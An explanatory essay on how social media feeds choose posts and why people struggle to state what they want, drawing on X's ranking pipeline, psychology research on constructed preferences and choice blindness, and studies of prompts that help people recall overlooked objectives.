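# Why people struggle to say what they want, and which interfaces help them

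## What a feed needs to know and what people can tell it

A social media feed is a sequence of posts that a platform picks and orders for each user. Platforms have mostly made that choice by tracking behaviour, above all what people click on and how long they look. They could instead let people say what they want, but many people find it hard to say. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical request from its experiment: "I would like to see unbiased news in my feed." The participant added only that the stories should be reliable and well sourced.

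A friend would understand this request, but it leaves most of the decisions open when used to choose among thousands of posts. It doesn't specify a country, a length, whether a post must link to its source, or whether a calm opinion piece counts as news. After an interview with a language model, the same participant's request ran to about a page. It specified news focused on the United States, with foreign events only where they clearly affect Americans. The best posts would summarise verified facts in two to four sentences, in a tone that was not alarmist, and link to a reputable outlet. Capital letters, excessive emojis and long runs of statistics would count against a post. On a scale from 0 to 1, unlabelled speculation would score 0, and an accurate summary that named its outlet but had no link would score between 0.3 and 0.5.

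The language model wrote up the long version, so the finer gradations may come partly from the model. Still, another person who wanted unbiased news could have made the opposite choice on nearly every one of these points, for instance by asking for long analyses full of figures about Kenya.

### How a feed is made

The detail matters because a feed has so many posts to choose from. Twitter users write roughly 400 million new posts a day, and each user reads a few hundred at most, according to Lasser and Poechhacker's *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025). A paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, describes broadly the same process at all the large platforms it reviews. They collect candidate posts, filter them, score the rest and rank them. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because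 it released the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The account below follows the description that X (2026) published with a later version of the code.

*Collecting.* X gathers recent posts from the accounts a user follows and adds posts from strangers. Only posts collected at this step can appear in the feed. To find the strangers' posts, X turns the user's engagement history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. This step therefore needs a list of followed accounts and a record of the user's past behaviour. Our news reader would have to supply outlets, reporters and a region.

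In the filtering stage, X removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted keywords. Each rule either keeps a post or removes it. Users tell the filter what to exclude, but bias is hard to exclude this way because no single word identifies it.

*Scoring.* A model predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on a post, among them liking it, replying, lingering over it, and reporting it. The score is a weighted sum:

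score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The choice of weights has large effects. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reply has up to 27 times the weight of a like, based on code that Twitter published in 2023. Suppose a sober news summary has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while a furious post about the same event has a 4% chance of each. Counting only these two actions, with weights of 1 and 27, the summary scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 and the furious post scores 0.04 + 1.08 = 1.12. The user contributes only past behaviour to this step. To score posts by a stated wish instead, a system would need to know what makes one acceptable post better than another, and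 how much to lower a post's score for a missing link or a shrill headline.

Filtering and scoring call for different kinds of statement. Popowski and colleagues at first handled both in a single instruction to a language model, but posts on topics a user had ruled out received high ratings because they had other qualities the user liked. The researchers therefore separated the two steps.

*Ordering.* X lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, then sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. Around this point, platforms also insert advertisements and may spread out topics. The model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a single post's score can't express a wish about *feed composition*, which is the proportions, variety and balance of the whole feed. Platforms need to handle such wishes separately, for example when a reader wants news to fill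 a third of the feed.

Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* sets out a similar sequence for Facebook, from signals about past engagement to predictions and then to ranking.

### Stated, revealed and reflective preferences

Platforms rely on behaviour for a practical reason. They want to keep users entertained, but Lasser and Poechhacker point out that this aim is too general to determine which post to show next. Engagement is easy to record for every post, and it predicts whether people will come back. Asking people after each post whether they liked it would be more direct, but the paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute reports finding no platform that did so.

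A *revealed preference* is what a person seems to want, as inferred from behaviour such as clicks or viewing time. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want when asked. Economists have often trusted revealed preferences more, because people's answers may not predict what they do, and people may say what they think the questioner hopes to hear. But people also click in haste, and on things they would rather not have seen.

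*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) adds the *reflective preference*, which is what a person wants after considering their goals and how they wish to spend their attention. Someone might watch video game clips every evening (a revealed preference) but request more science when asked (a stated preference). After looking back over a week of viewing, the same person might decide that a few game clips are a fine way to unwind and that the problem is how long each session lasts. Some other researchers treat any survey answer as a reflective preference, although a quick tap on "yes" may involve very little reflection.

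Measuring how far revealed and stated preferences diverge requires data on both from the same people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected both from 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, while hiding the page. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological list served as a baseline to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people follow. Participants then saw the tweets from both lists in random order and answered, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

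Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed, so the ranking was a success judged by revealed preference. When asked, however, participants rated its tweets only slightly higher than the chronological ones (0.06 standard deviations), and they rated its political tweets lower (0.18). The tweets it selected also expressed more anger across all topics (0.47), and the political ones showed more hostility towards the opposing side (0.24). Our hypothetical news reader would probably have disliked many of these tweets.

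Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's answers. The resulting top ten contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement ranking, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. A person's stated preferences can conflict. Someone may sincerely ask for unbiased news and then approve mainly of posts from their own side.

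The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall, and the audit captured a single moment. It had only about twenty tweets per person to re-sort, so it gives at best a rough idea of what a full feed built on stated preferences would contain. But newer data from X point the same way. Among 715 American users, Epstein and colleagues found that the values people said they held correlated positively with the values expressed by the accounts they followed (0.302) and negatively with the values the ranking amplified (−0.150).

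### Why a statement can fail

Participants in the Twitter audit judged tweets that were in front of them, which is easier than describing a feed from scratch. To describe a feed, a person has to produce a *specification*, meaning the description, rules or weights that a system uses to select and order content. The page-long version of the news request and a list of muted words are both specifications. *Preference elicitation* is any procedure for finding out what a person wants by asking, showing options or observing answers.

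Popowski and colleagues call their news reader's difficulty the *articulation gap*, the difference between what would satisfy a person and what that person manages to specify unaided. They consider it a major reason custom feeds remain uncommon even though the tools for building them exist, and their experiment found that an interview helps. Barua and colleagues put more weight on effort, since few people will build a feed from nothing when a ready-made one is a tap away. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the low take-up of custom feeds alone which matters more.

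The gap matters more as the tools improve. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reported in October that Facebook users can now add or remove interests by writing to a chatbot. When a platform accepts whole sentences, more depends on what people write. A statement can fail for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies.

People may not have decided what they want. Our news reader may never have considered whether a well-argued opinion piece belongs in an unbiased feed, and would then form an answer only when asked. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. Competing goals have the same effect. Someone who wants to be well informed and also to feel less anxious has to decide how to balance the two before they can say what they want.

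A reader may instead have a firm view but forget to mention it. Popowski and colleagues observe that people tend to describe feeds by broad topic and leave out what they would want removed. People who ask for news rarely think to add "and no posts in capital letters", though many would object to such posts.

Sometimes people know exactly what they want but can't express it with the controls they have. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had people build feeds from sources, filters and sorting rules. Some could state a preference in a sentence but could not find a keyword that captured it. Letting people use plain language solves only part of this problem. In *Bonsai* (2025), a study of a system that builds feeds from written goals, one participant found that it "can be difficult to articulate in natural language our specific interests". Some participants would have preferred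 to give examples of posts they liked or disliked.

Finally, a statement that was right when the person made it may be wrong now. A reader who asked for every update during an election may want almost none the following month, but the old instruction still applies.

An interviewer can easily confuse these cases, especially the unsettled want and the forgotten one. A reader who says "no, leave those out" when asked about opinion pieces may be remembering a view they already held or forming one on the spot. Asking again later in different words would give some indication of which it was, since the answer should be less likely to change if the reader has held the view for a long time.

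All four are problems with the message itself. A platform can also receive a good message and give it little weight, and better questions will not fix that. The paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that feed algorithms serve advertisers first and users second, because platforms sell user attention. Many platforms do use survey answers and "show less" clicks in their rankings, but Milli and colleagues note that these signals are scarce next to engagement data and that engagement still dominates. This may not be bad faith, since scarce signals are harder to predict from. Listening to users isn't always bad for business, either. At a workshop with 18 experts from seven large platforms, participants agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention.

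On X, the effect of a user's statement can depend on where it enters the pipeline. If a user mutes a word, the filter removes every post that contains it. "Not interested" is one of the fifteen actions the model predicts, so it contributes one term to the score, and enough expected replies can outweigh it. Barua and colleagues describe a related drift, in which a user's everyday clicks gradually pull the feed away from what the user asked for. The user's stated wish has not changed, so asking the user again would produce the same answer.

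## When there is no settled preference to report

If an interviewer asked our news reader about opinion pieces for the first time, the reader would probably construct a preference within seconds, and it may depend on how the interviewer worded the question. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews more than two decades of experiments and concludes that people often form preferences this way, especially in complex or unfamiliar decisions such as those about jobs, homes and surgery.

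In *Value Elicitation* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range from people having an opinion ready on whatever they might be asked to having only a few basic values, from which they must work out what they think about anything specific. A feed calls for both kinds of answer. Most people know whether they can stand a particular politician, but few already have a view on how far a missing source link should lower a post's score.

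### Opposite answers to equivalent questions

The evidence for construction began with gambling. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of the early experiments on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. A typical pair of bets looked like this:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, wins 12 chips | 1 in 12, loses 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, wins 79 chips | 10 in 12, loses 5 chips |

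Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Players first chose between them and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the two about equally often but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher.

If people had a single ranking of bets, choosing between bets and pricing them should both reveal it. Someone whose choices and prices conflict can also lose money without playing either bet. A player might prefer the safer bet but value it at 10 chips and the long shot at 15. An experimenter can sell the player the long shot for 15 chips, swap it for the preferred safer bet, and buy that back for 10. The player has then lost five chips, and the trades can be repeated. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people kept to their answers even so.

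Economists tried hard to get rid of these reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections, including that participants behave oddly around psychologists, and designed experiments to address them, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Feeds offer plenty of repetition, but a reader who gives inconsistent answers faces no obvious penalty.

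Preference reversals happen partly because people give more weight to whatever resembles the answer they have to produce. When they price a bet, they seem to start from the amount they could win, which is also in money, and adjust downwards for the odds, usually too little. In a test Slovic describes, researchers replaced some of the cash prizes with things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

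Choices are also biased towards whatever is easiest to defend. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. Other groups did a matching task, in which they saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Psychologists call this the prominence effect, because the more important attribute counts for more in a choice than in a matching task.

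The same thing could happen with feeds. Our reader might pick the one of two sample feeds with more serious journalism, then give entertainment a good deal of weight when setting sliders. It isn't obvious which answer the platform should believe, and the platform can't assume that numbers are the safer option. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* reports 22 studies of everyday purchases and argues that people who name a price are less sensitive to context because they can use what they know of market prices. Posts have no market price, so someone setting a slider has no comparable reference point.

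### Reasons, swapped photographs and arbitrary numbers

Interviewers usually ask people to explain their preferences, and explaining a preference can change it. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Some students wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating it, while the rest filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The ratings of students who gave reasons had an average correlation of 0.11 with the tasters' rankings, compared with 0.55 for the other students. Wilson and Schooler propose that people write down what is easy to put into words, such as a jam's texture, and then adjust their liking to match.

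The jam result leaves room for doubt because it shows agreement with experts, which is not the same as knowing your own taste. In a 1993 follow-up that better addresses this doubt, Wilson and colleagues had students choose a poster to take home. Those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their poster a few weeks later. The follow-up came from largely the same research group and used a different task, so it supports the idea without repeating the original experiment. In a feed interview, a reader asked "why?" may mention whatever is easy to name, such as a topic or a political leaning, and miss the tone that made a post pleasant to read.

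In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed about 13% of the swaps. Many of those who didn't notice explained the choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. The finding, known as choice blindness, has held up well in other settings. In 2010, the same group repeated the test on supermarket shoppers who had tasted jams or smelled teas, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

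Choice blindness casts more doubt on people's explanations than on their preferences. A participant may have genuinely, if mildly, liked the first face and failed to check the card. But a fluent explanation doesn't prove that someone has a settled preference.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had business students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, say whether they would pay that much for each of several products, and then bid for the products. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth bid about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth bid about $16. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein stress in *Making Better Decisions* that this happened in an auction, among people who knew some economics. Nearly everyone still bid more for the keyboard than for a trackball, so the students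 could rank the products sensibly even though they had very little idea how much either was worth.

This result has replicated the least well. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that random numbers had only weak effects on how people priced ordinary goods. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another experiment from the 2003 paper, about payment for listening to unpleasant noises, and found a much smaller effect than the original. Arbitrary numbers probably do affect valuations, but the keyboard bids are a poor guide to how much. A slider that starts at 50% may therefore influence the answer without determining it.

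### Answers assembled from memory

These experiments show that people's answers change, but not how people construct them. In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson propose that they do it mostly by remembering. When people are asked what they think of something, they search their memory by asking themselves a series of questions, such as what they like about it and what is wrong with it, usually without noticing. They tend to collect the points on one side before turning to the other.

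The order matters because recalling some things makes competing things harder to recall for a while. Weber and Johnson give the example of someone who has just moved house and has almost remembered the new phone number, but can no longer recall it after a clerk reads out the old one. Similarly, a person who has just listed everything good about an option will have more trouble thinking of its faults.

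The order in which people consider things depends on the task. People choosing one of three CDs begin with what they like, and people rejecting one begin with what they dislike. Someone selling a house thinks first of its good features, while a buyer may start with its drawbacks. This would help explain why sellers ask for more than buyers offer. Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan tested the idea with mugs in 2007. When they had people list their thoughts in the opposite of the usual order, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices disappeared.

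An interviewer who opens with "What would you like to see more of?" may therefore end up with a different feed from one who opens with "What are you tired of?", even if both ask both questions. The reader may mention the same considerations in both interviews but weigh them differently, so this is a separate problem from forgetting a criterion.

Surroundings also make some considerations come to mind more readily. In an online shop, a background of blue sky and clouds made people think of comfort and made them more likely to choose a comfortable, expensive sofa over a cheaper one. Effects like this call for some caution. Weber and Johnson also cite a well-known experiment in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, but Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce that result in 2012 when they timed the walkers automatically.

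Asking can have lasting effects too. In research that Weber and Johnson review, people who answered one question about whether they intended to buy a computer bought about a third more computers over the following months. If the same is true of feeds, a survey asking whether someone plans to read more science could lead them to read more of it, and their clicks would then seem to confirm the survey.

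Preferences can still be stable under the memory account. A person who has read the news for twenty years has many past reactions to draw on, and whichever ones they recall will usually lead to similar answers. Someone who has never thought about opinion pieces has much less to draw on, so the first thing that comes to mind has more influence on their answer.

### What makes an answer last

If people construct preferences mainly when they are new to something, the right kind of experience should give them settled ones. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tested this with annoying noise, which nobody had preferences about. They paid 84 students to listen to harsh sounds that varied in loudness and length. Each sound earned them points, which determined most of their pay.

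The students had twenty rounds of practice, in one of four forms. Some only read descriptions of the sounds, and others read the descriptions and heard the sounds. A third group chose between two sounds and heard the one they picked, but the choice was trivial because the sounds differed only in how many points they earned. The last group faced real trade-offs, such as six seconds at loudness 6 for 0.15 points or six seconds at loudness 7 for 0.40. Everyone then compared 45 pairs of new sounds. Preferences settled fastest among the students who had faced real trade-offs. Two further studies found that making choices, and making them repeatedly, also made preferences more stable.

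Choosing between two posts that each have something the other lacks probably does more to settle a reader's preferences than reading about categories of posts. But a settled preference isn't necessarily a good one, since a person can settle on an answer they first arrived at by chance.

Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, report a finding that at first seems to contradict this. They asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as the length of the commute, before offering them two imaginary jobs. One had a private office and an 18-minute commute, but paid $600 less than average and had little holiday. The other paid $800 more than average and had generous holidays, but came with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. By the time the students had decided, their ratings had shifted to favour the job they chose. On a scale from 0 to 8, the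 average importance they gave to their chosen job's weak points had fallen from 5.7 to 4.57.

A week later, the students' ratings of each feature's desirability had returned to about where they started. The importance ratings recovered less clearly, and the average for the chosen job's weak points was still only 4.75. In a second experiment with 82 students, the shift faded within 15 minutes. Simon and colleagues conclude that people temporarily change their preferences to reach a decision.

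The two studies measured different things, so both can be right. Hoeffler and Ariely measured how quickly people became consistent over dozens of choices whose results they had to listen to. The job experiment measured the temporary shift in students' preferences when they made only one or two imaginary choices. It is a reason for a feed not to save the weights a person gives right after choosing between two sample feeds, because those weights may reflect the effort of choosing more than what the person will want tomorrow.

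### The case for preferences that exist before the question

Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar who had himself demonstrated several construction effects, came to think that the field had overstated them. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow* (2008), he accepts that construction often matters but argues that much of the evidence only shows that people are bad at judging absolute values and trade-offs, so they rely on whatever comparison is in front of them. The keyboard auction fits this reading well, since the students knew which product they valued more but had trouble naming a price.

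Simonson uses the term "inherent preferences" for dispositions that a person carries for a long time, possibly without knowing it, until something brings them out. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift discuss his example of the Nintendo Wii, a games console with a motion-sensitive controller, in *The Synthesis of Preference*. Nobody could have asked for that controller before seeing one, but many people may already have had a strong liking for lifelike games. Similarly, our reader may never have asked for short news summaries with links but may still recognise them at once as the right thing.

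Kivetz and colleagues argue against the view that preferences are purely constructed. In a standard demonstration, experimenters add a third option that is plainly worse than option A but not plainly worse than option B, and more people then choose A. This only works if people can tell that the new option is worse than A, so the experiment depends on a preference they already had. Kivetz and colleagues also criticize researchers for looking for surprising effects in artificial settings and seldom checking whether those effects last.

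In reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) argues that theories of construction have always allowed for stable preferences and that Simonson's notion of an inherent preference is unclear. The objection about clarity is serious. If a reader loves the linked summaries, Simonson can say that they awakened a dormant preference, and a constructionist can say that the presentation created it. Kivetz and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Simonson, concede that it is currently hard to test which of the two explains a given choice.

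Consistency over time won't settle the dispute, because a person who constructs an answer from the same memories in the same situation will get the same result each time. A better test would vary the situation and measure how much of the answer moves. Kivetz and colleagues describe a model by Amos Tversky and Simonson that makes this precise:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)

Here V is how much a person values option x when it appears in the set of options S. The part of that value that doesn't depend on the other options is v(x), the part that does is g(x, S), and θ is the weight on g. If θ is close to zero, asking people what they want mostly uncovers a preference they already had.

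Researchers could estimate something like θ for feeds by having the same people judge the same posts alongside different ones, in different orders, and through both choices and sliders. Testing for dormant preferences would take a further step. Researchers could first measure people's broad dispositions, such as a dislike of alarm or a taste for detail, then weeks later show them a kind of post none of them had seen. If the early measurements predicted who liked it regardless of how researchers presented it, that would support Simonson's view. If the presentation predicted people's reactions better, the constructionists would have the stronger case.

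Even this design has a weakness, because context affects how much people enjoy a thing as well as how much they expect to enjoy it, according to *Preference construction and preference stability*. Satisfaction with a feed is therefore not a neutral measure, and the researchers would also have to vary the setting in which people used the new posts. People very likely have strong dispositions about some questions, such as cruelty or boredom, and almost none about others, such as whether a missing link should lower a post's score by a tenth.

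### A building code for questions

Platforms have to ask users what they want before this dispute is settled. Environmental economists faced the same difficulty earlier, when they had to value things nobody buys, such as wetlands and clean air. They usually described an imaginary market and asked people what they would pay, a practice that has led to what Fischhoff (2005) calls "acrimonious debates". In one experiment Slovic reports, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer and also put a price on each. About 41% preferred the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer.

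Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993) that survey designers should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". On this view, a survey is supposed to help people construct their answers, so the right criticism of a survey is that it does this badly, not that it influences them. The researchers recommended that people say which aspects of a good matter to them, judge the options on each aspect, decide how much of one they would give up for another, and only then combine the results. Our news reader would consider accuracy, tone, length and region separately before deciding how to trade them off.

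*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) calls for a "building code" for preferences. It describes faults that can occur while people construct a preference and offers guidelines for reducing them. The experiments above give examples of these faults, such as answers that depend on whether people choose between options or price them, and choices based only on the most respectable attribute.

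A code of this kind would have an interviewer look for faults in an answer before accepting it. If our reader picks a sample feed because it is the most accurate, the interviewer could ask how much duller a feed could be before the extra accuracy stopped being worth it. If the sliders then point to a different feed, the interviewer would show the reader both results and ask them to choose, rather than averaging the two without telling them. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes an attempt to apply the code. People learn the judgment tasks, practise them on a familiar decision, and then apply them to the real problem with more deliberate thought. Two managers of oyster habitats tried the procedure, and their final weights seemed free of the prominence effect, which is encouraging but weak evidence from so few participants.

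Payne and colleagues also argue that the code should depend on whether the aim is prediction or design. To predict what people will tap on tomorrow evening, a platform should measure their preferences under similar conditions, including the haste and distraction. If the aim is to design a feed people will be glad to have for a year, the platform should slow them down and point out the trade-offs. Because this slower method is meant for design, it hasn't failed just because it predicts clicks poorly.

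### When help becomes steering

If an interviewer's questions help shape what the user wants, the interview can no longer be defended as merely finding out what that is. The same problem came up some time ago in medicine. Informed consent is usually described as the doctor supplying the facts and the patient supplying the values. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose argument Slovic summarises, pointed out that this description fails if patients form their preferences while the doctor is explaining the options. The doctor is then helping to create those preferences, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. MacLean offered no simple rules for this, but thought it would take far more conversation than doctors normally have with their patients.

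Some recent work on training AI systems changes people's answers on purpose. Developers often train models on people's judgments about which of two behaviours is better, using a formula for how people make those judgments. If the formula is wrong, the model learns the wrong preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) tried to make people fit the formula. Participants compared short clips from a simple driving game whose scoring they had learned. One formula assumes that people prefer the clip that earns more points, and another assumes that they prefer the clip in which the driver made better decisions. The second formula can favour a driver who takes the best route but hasn't yet arrived over one who drives badly but picks up a few points. The researchers showed people the quantities used in the intended formula, trained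 them to apply it, or reworded the question. All three methods moved people's answers towards that formula.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed a preference without changing the underlying goal. That claim is easy to accept for the game, because the researchers had set the scoring themselves, but a feed has no official score. An interface that trains our reader to judge posts by accuracy alone might help the reader express an existing goal more clearly, or it might supply the goal. The reader's answers would look equally consistent in either case.

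One response is to rely less on preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people build preferences out of reasons and values, and sometimes can't rank two options because the values involved don't share a scale. In their account, people judge options by several standards, weigh those standards against each other where they can, and then act. A system that records only the final choice loses the reasons behind it and will generalise badly. They propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their role and are agreed among the people affected. A news feed would then work somewhat like a conscientious editor, who wouldn't change the front page because of one reader's odd answer to a question.

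This partly protects a feed from quirks of wording, but it helps less with choices that should be the reader's. Standards of good editing don't determine whether a particular person should see a lot of football, and people who disagree about what counts as unbiased will also disagree about what a conscientious editor would do.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that influence on preferences is unavoidable and ask how to govern it. They treat every elicitation as an intervention, so they think designers should consider how a person's preferences change over time as well as whether the system satisfies the current ones. They want those changes to be coherent, well informed and free of manipulation. They also want the changes to leave people more capable, and people to endorse them on reflection.

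Endorsement is the most natural of these tests, but also the easiest to distort. Participants in the choice blindness experiments defended choices they had never made. If a platform steers someone towards a feed and then asks "Does this look right?", a yes proves very little. A yes a week later would be stronger evidence, because any bias from making the decision would have had time to fade. It would be stronger still if the person expressed the same view when the question was worded the other way round.

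People also draw reasonable conclusions from the way someone asks them. Sher, McKenzie and colleagues argue that some apparent biases come from treating the wording or the set of options as a clue. If a feed builder starts the news slider at a third, a new user may take that as a recommendation from someone who has seen what works for others. That is sensible if the designer chose the setting because earlier users were happy with it, but not if the designer chose it because it sells more advertising, and the user can't tell which from the screen.

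Who gains from the answer therefore matters as much as how the question sounds, and so does whether the reader could easily have answered differently. An interviewer who tells our reader that most people find opinion pieces untrustworthy, and offers to remove them, has largely decided the answer. An interviewer could instead show the reader two good opinion pieces and two bad ones, explain what the reader would lose by removing all opinion pieces, and make keeping them as easy as dropping them. This would still shape the answer, but in a way the reader can see and resist.

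## What people leave out, and interviews that recover it

People also leave out things they decided long ago. An interviewer then only has to help them remember, which raises fewer worries about steering them than helping them form a new preference does.

### Missing half of what matters

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how much people forget when they think about important decisions. An objective is anything a person wants a decision to achieve, such as keeping costs down or learning a new skill. In the first study, 62 MBA students imagined choosing a business school, a choice they had all recently made, and wrote down every objective that mattered to them. They then ticked the objectives that applied to them on a master list of 28, which included location and the choice of electives, and matched their own entries to the ones they had ticked. The researchers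 counted a ticked objective as missed if it matched nothing the student had written.

The researchers repeated the exercise with executive MBA students and then with students who were looking for a summer internship. The table gives the averages per person.

| Decision | People | Objectives ticked as relevant | Listed unaided | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
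| Executive MBA programme | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, people missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later called relevant, and many of these were important to them. In the first study, 71% of students had missed at least one of their top five. The executive students ranked their objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35% had missed the one they ranked first. The internship students had a week to think, a reminder halfway through, and encouragement to consult other people. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

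Carelessness with the first list doesn't seem to explain what people left out, because in the first study those who wrote the least didn't tick the most new objectives later. Research on constructed preferences raises a harder doubt. A student may begin to want the pride of landing a prestigious internship only when reading about it. The timing of the internship ratings offers some reassurance. Students gave them about five days after seeing the master list, so temporary enthusiasm of the kind Simon and colleagues found would have had time to fade.

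The figure of one half depends on the master list. If the researchers had split "compensates me well" into salary, housing and travel, people would probably have missed more. The students also matched their entries generously. One student matched having colleagues from many cultures and disciplines to "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers", which made the original list look more complete than it was.

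Bond and colleagues also describe a business case. In the 1990s the disc-drive maker Seagate bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to combine them into one company. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each about what the new company should achieve, prompting them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and let them correct the written results. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 (36%), and only one had named more than half. The group agreed that the full list represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence of forgetting than the student studies, because executives with different jobs may have reasonably left some matters to each other.

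Bond and colleagues acknowledge that none of this research tested whether people who forget objectives make worse decisions. A student who forgot to list "is enjoyable to do" may still notice on a visit that the office is miserable. But a system that builds a feed from a written description can't rank posts by a criterion the description leaves out.

People overlook options as well as objectives. Siebert and Keeney (2015) found in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* that people identify less than half of their alternatives when the full set isn't obvious. A reader who has only seen feeds sorted by topic may not realise a feed could also select for tone.

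### Prompts that bring more to mind

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond and colleagues studied what causes these gaps and how to close them. They first had students list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them what they had missed, and asked why. About 49% gave answers that the researchers classed as thinking too narrowly, such as focusing on only a few things. Another 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough, and only 6% said they couldn't put their objectives into words. The choice blindness experiments give us reason not to rely heavily on such explanations.

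The researchers also reanalysed the three earlier studies after sorting each master list into four groups of similar objectives. In the first study, people had listed an average of 2.60 objectives from the group they covered best, compared with an expected 1.84 if they had remembered objectives at random. They had listed 0.58 from the group they covered worst, compared with an expected 1.36. This suggests that people get stuck in one part of a problem, but chance could account for a good part of the gap. The researchers identified each person's best and worst groups after seeing the answers, and the best of four groups will usually be above average even if people remember objectives at random.

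In one experiment, twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then received headings, such as personal objectives after graduating, and added an average of 4.5 more. But a second try without the headings might have produced the same increase.

To separate the two, Bond and colleagues gave some MBA students headings from the start. These students listed 12.7 objectives on average, compared with 9.2 for students who had only a blank page, but both groups missed an average of 7.9 objectives that they later ticked. The headings seem to have led students to divide their objectives more finely without covering a wider range.

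A third group saw four sample objectives at the top of the page and missed 10.8. Memory researchers have found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. The choice of samples may have made this worse. Three of the four were the school's reputation, its ranking and its faculty's reputation, so students may have kept thinking about prestige. More varied samples might do less harm.

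In the largest experiment, 295 students listed their objectives for an internship, 6.4 on average, and then each received one of six prompts to try again. Five of the prompts opened with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more without much extra effort.

| Request | Average number added | Share who added any |
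|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Simply inviting people to check their list made very little difference, probably because most thought they had finished. The warning made about five times as much difference, and higher targets produced longer lists. Adding headings to the warning had an effect small enough to be chance. People told to find nine more objectives may pad their lists. Their ratings don't suggest padding, since they gave their additions 7.23 for importance and their original entries 7.28, but few people would want to rate their own additions as trivial.

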